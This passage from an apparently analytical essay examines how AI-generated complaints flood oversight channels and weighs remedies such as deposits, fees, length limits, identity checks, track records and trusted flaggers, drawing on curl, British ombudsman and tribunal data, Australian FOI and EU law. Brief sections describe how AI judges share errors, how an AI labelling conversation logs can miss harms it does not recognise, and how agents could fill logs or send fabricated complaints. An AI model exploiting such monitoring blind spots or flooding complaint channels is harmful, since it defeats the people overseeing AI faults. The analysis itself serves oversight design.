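Using another company's model reduces this risk but does not remove it. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. A second AI's agreement that a complaint is baseless is therefore weaker evidence than it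 appears. People need to check some of the rejected complaints, preferably people who do not answer to the team that built the model.

The developer may also prefer not to find the fault. Dai, Raji and colleagues (*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, 2025) point out that a company that runs its own channel has the fullest information and can fix what it finds, but may define the channel too narrowly, ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside body can apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it usually sees little beyond the reports, and many projects run by such bodies depend on grants and eventually close.

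### Searching the usage logs

A developer can also search its conversation records, including those of users who never complain, for faults. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations and has Claude label each group to reveal patterns of use that nobody thought to look for. But if Claude does not recognise an answer as harmful, its label for the group may not mention the harm.

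Complaints and logs are most useful together, because a developer can learn what to look for from a complaint and use the logs to measure how common it is. Suppose wrong doses appear in 2,000 of 10 million conversations. If an AI searched them all, found 90% of the cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations, it would flag 1,800 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. If a complaint led the developer to search only the 50,000 conversations about doses of one drug, and these contained all the cases, the AI would flag the same 1,800 real cases but only 480 false ones. Staff could then check a random sample of the flagged conversations to estimate the total number of real cases.

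Privacy safeguards limit what such a search can find. A developer might remove names and let analysts see only summaries of groups with at least 100 users. This would protect individuals but hide a fault that affected 20 people, unless one of them reported it.

Conversation logs are harder to flood than complaint forms, but agents could still fill them with conversations designed to produce bad answers. The logs also record only what the user and the AI wrote, so a developer can see that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose but not whether anyone took it.

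Regulators and journalists usually cannot search these logs, but some business customers can search their own. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations, for example, can compare doctors' complaints with the AI's notes and the doctors' corrections. The hospital cannot repair the model, but it can warn staff about the errors it finds and press the developer to fix them.

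## Does making complaints costly again help, and whom does it exclude?

Overseers can also try to discourage weak complaints by charging for them, limiting them or checking who sends them. These are all forms of friction, meaning anything that makes a complaint harder or more expensive to submit. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to flooding in 56% of the 84 cases they studied. Governments added friction in 14 cases, introduced AI tools in 21 and made small changes to the service in 13. For example, Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from commenting on the energy plan, while Brazil adopted AI tools to spot forged medical certificates in disability benefit claims.

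Friction is attractive because it is quick to add. An office that already takes payments can raise a fee almost at once, while redesigning a service can take years. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to stop most flooding, as it did in earlier surges, but they did not measure how well any of these responses worked. They also warn that friction deters poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

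### What a deposit can sort

A refundable deposit looks fairer than a fee, because people with good complaints get their money back. Suppose a successful complaint is worth 5 to the person who makes it, and a failed one forfeits a deposit of 2. If *p* is the chance of success, complaining pays when

5*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed 2/7, or about 29%. People who think their chances are worse than that stay away, and the overseer never has to read their complaints.

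This works only if the overseer can tell true complaints from false ones. The table shows the average outcome for honest complainants and for fabricators when the checks are good and when they are poor.

| Complainant | Chance that the overseer accepts the complaint | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, good checks | 90% | +4.3 |
| Fabricator, good checks | 10% | −1.3 |
| Honest, poor checks | 25% | −0.25 |
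| Fabricator, poor checks | 40% | +0.8 |

If complaints are checked poorly, the deposit drives away honest people and leaves the fabricators. A fabricator who gains 0.8 per complaint has an incentive to send 10,000. Checks that err this badly in both directions would be extreme, but each kind of error is plausible. A regulator who cannot get the stored conversation may reject most true complaints, and a support desk that judges refund claims by their wording may accept many false ones.

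The 29% threshold also assumes that everyone values the money equally. If losing the deposit of 2 hurts a poor complainant as much as losing 8 would hurt other people, that person needs a 62% chance of success for complaining to be worthwhile. Someone who cannot spare the deposit cannot complain at all, however strong the case. A competitor who values success at 100 needs only a 2% chance.

People who report a danger to others often gain very little themselves. If warning a developer about a lethal dose gave a user satisfaction worth only 0.5, the same deposit would deter that user unless the chance of success was above 80%. The developer might value the warning at thousands of times the deposit, but that doesn't affect the user's decision.

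### Deposits on bug reports

Some programmes that pay for bug reports already take deposits. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at 25 USDC (about $25 in digital currency), which the reporter loses if the report is invalid. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example, but reporters who make an honest mistake get the money back. They lose it only for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, deliberate exaggeration or repeated abuse.

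Cantina's rule protects honest people who can't predict whether they are right. But it requires someone to judge how much effort a report took and whether AI wrote it, and readers are bad at judging both. A careful reporter who used a language model to write in a second language could lose $100 because the report sounds AI-written.

Ethereum, a blockchain network, makes people destroy a small amount of its currency before they can report a bug. It never refunds this payment, which therefore penalises true reports as well as false ones. But nobody profits from rejecting a report, as the receiver would if it kept a deposit. Ethereum offers rewards of up to $2,000 for minor bugs and up to $1 million for critical ones. If the payment were $10 and the reward $2,000, a sender would break even with one success in 200 reports, so the payment would stop only the most careless mass reporting.

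curl's old figures show how hard it is to choose the amount. Its smallest reward was $500. With a forfeitable deposit of $25, reporting would have paid for anyone with a chance of success above 4.8%, so a typical reporter of early 2026, when one report in 20 or 30 was a real vulnerability, would have been close to giving up. A $100 deposit would have raised the threshold to about 17%, or one in six, which was the average success rate before AI. The larger deposit would therefore have deterred many of the people curl used to rely on.

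In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Stenberg wrote, "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." Two months later he argued against a refundable fee. He accepted that it would slow people down, but thought it rather hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling the money. curl stopped paying rewards instead. Now that successful reports earn nothing, reporters would risk losing even a small deposit with no chance of a reward.

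### Two British fees with opposite results

On 1 April 2025 Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives, such as claims management companies, £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. They got £175 back if the ombudsman upheld the complaint. Consumers who complained directly still paid nothing. The service's *Charging professional representatives* compares the years before and after the change, excluding complaints about motor finance commission.

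| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from representatives | 85,230 | 7,117 |
| Share of these upheld | 25% | 37% |
| Share of these abandoned | 19% | 1% |
| Cases direct from consumers | 156,533 | 178,215 |
| Share of these upheld | 35% | 30% |

The upheld shares for 2025/26 cover only the first three quarters, and many cases were still open when the ombudsman counted them. Even so, the fee seems to have worked as intended, because representatives mostly stopped sending cases in bulk and dropping many of them.

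The ombudsman concludes that access to justice has not suffered, because more people now complain directly, but its own figures suggest that fewer cases succeeded. If the upheld shares applied to every case, representatives' clients and direct complainants together won about 76,000 cases in the first year and 56,000 in the second, a fall of about a quarter. Both totals are too high if the shares exclude abandoned and withdrawn cases, but the proportional fall would be similar. Some of the decrease may reflect better behaviour by financial firms, or representatives who rushed to file before the fee began, and some may reflect valid complaints that people never made.

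Representatives told the ombudsman that they had dropped lower-value cases, and the arithmetic supports their account. A representative who takes 30% of an award and has a 90% chance of winning would need an award of at least £343 to cover the expected fee, so even a nearly certain claim for £200 would not be worth filing. Representatives also complained about having to pay months before any refund, and since April 2026 the ombudsman has charged most of them only when a case closes.

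Fees for Britain's employment tribunals had a much worse result. From July 2013, workers had to pay £390 to take a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, to a hearing, and £1,200 for a more complex one, such as discrimination. The UK Supreme Court, which ruled the fees unlawful in 2017, found that claims had fallen by 66–70%. The fees were partly meant to deter claims without merit, but the share of claims that succeeded fell.

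The size of the claims helps explain why. The median award for unlawful deductions from wages was £900. Leaving aside any chance of recovering the fee from the employer, a worker owed that much needed a 43% chance of winning to justify the £390 fee. For a race discrimination claim worth the median award of £4,831, a 25% chance was enough to justify the £1,200 fee. The fees could therefore deter a fairly strong wage claim but not a weaker discrimination claim. The share of successful race discrimination claims that brought less than £3,000 fell from 34% to 8%, which suggests that people with small claims were the ones who stopped claiming.

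Workers also had trouble predicting whether they would win, because employment law is complicated, few of them had a lawyer, and the employer often held the evidence. A claims company with thousands of similar cases can learn which ones succeed and stop sending the rest, but a worker with one case has to guess. The ombudsman therefore charged the people best able to sort complaints by merit, while the tribunal charged workers, who could not.

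Exemptions for the poor did not solve the problem. The government had expected 77% of claimants to qualify for full or partial relief from the fees, but even by 2016 only about 29% received any. Officials could also waive a fee in exceptional circumstances, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 claims. The fees also apparently led some employers to delay settling to see whether the worker would pay.

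An AI developer or regulator would do better to copy the ombudsman, charging businesses that file in bulk and letting individuals complain for free. But a user's own AI agent can now do much of what a claims company did, and it would file through the free route. The share of direct complaints that the ombudsman upheld has fallen, which is consistent with some weaker cases moving to that route, although nobody has shown that they did.

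### The fee that Australia did not introduce

In September 2025 Australia's government introduced a bill that would have let it charge for freedom of information requests for official documents. Ministers cited AI as one reason. The health minister said "we're sure" many anonymous requests "are AI or bot-generated" (Region, 2025). The fee would probably have been close to the $30 to $57.65 that most Australian states charge. The bill exempted people's requests for their own records, which made up 74% of all requests, and allowed waivers for hardship.

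Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a Senate committee report, sets out the objections to the fee. A hostile government could easily pay $50 per request, while a small news outlet might have to make a hundred requests a year, which would cost it $5,000. So the fee would have done least to stop the foreign actors whom ministers cited as a threat.

A $50 fee might have stopped some real abuse. Requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, rose nearly 24-fold in a year, and the regulator attributed many of them to a campaign to divert its staff from other work. Most came through a single website. Hardly any of those campaigners would have paid the fee. But a website that helps people send requests does not need AI, and there was little evidence that AI contributed to the wider problem. Officials said that some requests written with AI were very long and hard to understand. They had no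 duty to record such cases, however, and InDaily Queensland's *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill* (2026) reports that departments could not produce evidence of AI bots.

The government withdrew the bill on 5 March 2026 because it lacked the votes in the Senate, so there is no Australian result. The episode does show that an institution that wants fewer questions can use AI as a justification for limiting them. Requests had risen by 25% in a year, and public servants had spent more than a million hours on them. Those are serious problems, but there is no evidence in these figures that AI caused them.

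### Limits on length and number

The most common form of flooding in the government cases was longer and more complex submissions. A fee per complaint does not address this, but a length limit does. Senders cannot really use AI to get around the limit, because if a model cuts 200 pages to two, the reader has only two pages to read. Senders can split one long complaint into ten short ones, so the limit also has to apply to each grievance as a whole. It may hurt people with complicated problems, such as a business whose AI agent made a series of linked errors over several months.

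The Australian bill would have limited the receiver's work instead of the text, by letting agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. This is closer to what an overseer wants to limit. But processing time depends partly on the agency, and the Law Council of Australia pointed out that agencies with worse records systems would be able to refuse more requests. Similarly, a developer that kept poor logs could reject a complaint as too laborious to check. Investigators told the committee that some of their most important work, including an inquiry into hundreds of incidents in immigration detention, would have exceeded the cap.

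Limits on the number of complaints per person work only if the overseer can tell people apart. They also cut off honest heavy users. An overseer could instead accept all of a user's reports and count them as coming from one person.

When there are still too many complaints to investigate, choosing among them by lottery is fairer than asking complainants for more effort. mySociety describes how the British Academy, which funds research, scores applications and then picks partly at random among those above a threshold. An overseer could first pull out any complaints that describe serious danger, then choose the same way among the others that pass a basic test. Polishing a complaint beyond the threshold, with or without AI, would not improve its chances.

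### Names, persons and track records

Identity checks make limits and bans enforceable, whereas curl's bans were not. Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne has required a verified identity for reports to programmes that pay rewards. According to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), that quarter still brought more reports than any before it, 130% more than a year earlier. There might have been even more without the checks, but most of the surge evidently came from real people willing to give their names. Verifying their identities does not show whether their reports are true.

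Lee, who runs the company's report-checking operation, says the proportion of useful reports is improving but gives no figure. He credits several changes, including AI agents that now process nearly half of all reports and close the obvious duplicates and spam. Because these changes overlapped, it is impossible to separate their effects.

Identity checks also expose people. Australian journalists and civil society groups objected that whistleblowers use anonymous requests to reveal wrongdoing, and the government amended its bill so that, in many cases, someone else could file for them without naming them. An employee who reports that a hospital's AI system is inventing symptoms has the same reason to stay anonymous, and a user whose complaint would reveal an intimate conversation may too.

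Proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a distinct human being without revealing who, would reduce this conflict. An overseer could allow each person, say, five complaints a month without learning their names. Older tests, such as puzzles with distorted letters or pictures, no longer work reliably because AI can solve them. A credential issued after checking a document or a face would be harder to fake, but its holder could still sell it or let an agent use it to send fabricated complaints. People without the right document or device would need another way to submit complaints.

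A sender's track record is a better guide to a complaint than their name, since it shows how often they have been right. In January 2026 the Node.js project, which makes widely used software for running web applications, began to require that people reporting vulnerabilities have a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past accuracy. It had received over 30 reports in a month and could not keep up. At first newcomers could still send a few reports, but from 19 February they had to contact the security team through a chat service instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

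This rule suits professional bug hunters, who report often enough to build a score. Most people who complain about AI probably do not. The mother in Utah who warned the FTC about ChatGPT, for example, would have had no score. Track records are therefore better for deciding whom to answer first than for deciding who may complain. Someone can also use AI to build a good record with many trivial but accurate reports, then rely on that record to make a false one credible.

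### Trusted flaggers and penalties in EU law

The EU uses both rewards and penalties for people who report illegal content on online platforms. Article 22 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers". According to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026), national regulators grant this status to organisations that are expert in a particular field, independent of the platforms and accurate in their notices. Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports, and regulators can suspend or remove their status if too many of their notices are imprecise or badly supported.

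Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers everybody else. Platforms must temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones. They must warn the sender first and judge each case separately. They must also consider the share of the sender's notices that were unfounded as well as the number, which protects someone who sends 500 notices and gets 25 wrong.

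Such penalties are free for honest people, including poor ones, so they are much fairer than fees. But they catch only complaints that are plainly baseless, and AI is good at making baseless complaints look reasonable. They also have little effect on someone who can open a new account after each suspension. These articles concern illegal content that platforms host, so they probably do not cover most complaints about a chatbot's private answers. A developer could adopt similar rules voluntarily. For instance, a patients' organisation could become a trusted reporter of medical errors and pass on complaints from people who have no track record of their own.

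### When the developer sets the friction

The ombudsman had little to gain from either verdict, since it kept £75 of the representative's fee whichever side won. The other £175 went to the representative if the complaint succeeded and reduced the financial firm's bill if it failed. By contrast, a developer that handles complaints about its own AI pays for the checking, may have to pay for a repair or compensation, and might face the complaint again in a lawsuit. Users bear much of the harm if the complaint never reaches the developer.

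GitHub's rules for reporting security flaws are a close parallel, although they don't concern AI behaviour. GitHub now requires people who report flaws in its product to include a working demonstration of harm, and a report in a category it has ruled out may damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Requiring a demonstration is reasonable for technical flaws, since a reporter's AI can often build one. But a user who was manipulated by a chatbot could not produce anything comparable. A developer that required proof of harm from everyone would receive fewer complaints about manipulation, and could present the drop as an improvement in its model.

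Even a developer with good intentions could misjudge the effect of friction, because it never sees the complaints that friction prevents. It could measure the effect by giving a random sample of users an easier form. Suppose that 5% of users see a short form and send 400 complaints, of which 40 prove true. The other 95% see a long form and send 1,900, of which 380 prove true. The long form looks better, because 20% of its complaints prove true, compared with 10% for the short form. But if everyone had used the short form, the developer would have received about 800 true complaints, twice as many as if everyone had used the long one.

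Whether the longer form is worthwhile depends on which half of the complaints it removes. If the missing complaints repeat faults that the developer already knows about, the form has saved staff 6,000 checks and lost little information. If they include the only reports of a dangerous fault, or come mostly from people who write poorly or have little time, the developer has made a serious mistake. A regulator could require developers to run such a comparison and publish the results, including who gave up on the longer form. The developer would still decide how much effort a complaint takes, but outsiders could see which complaints were lost as a result.
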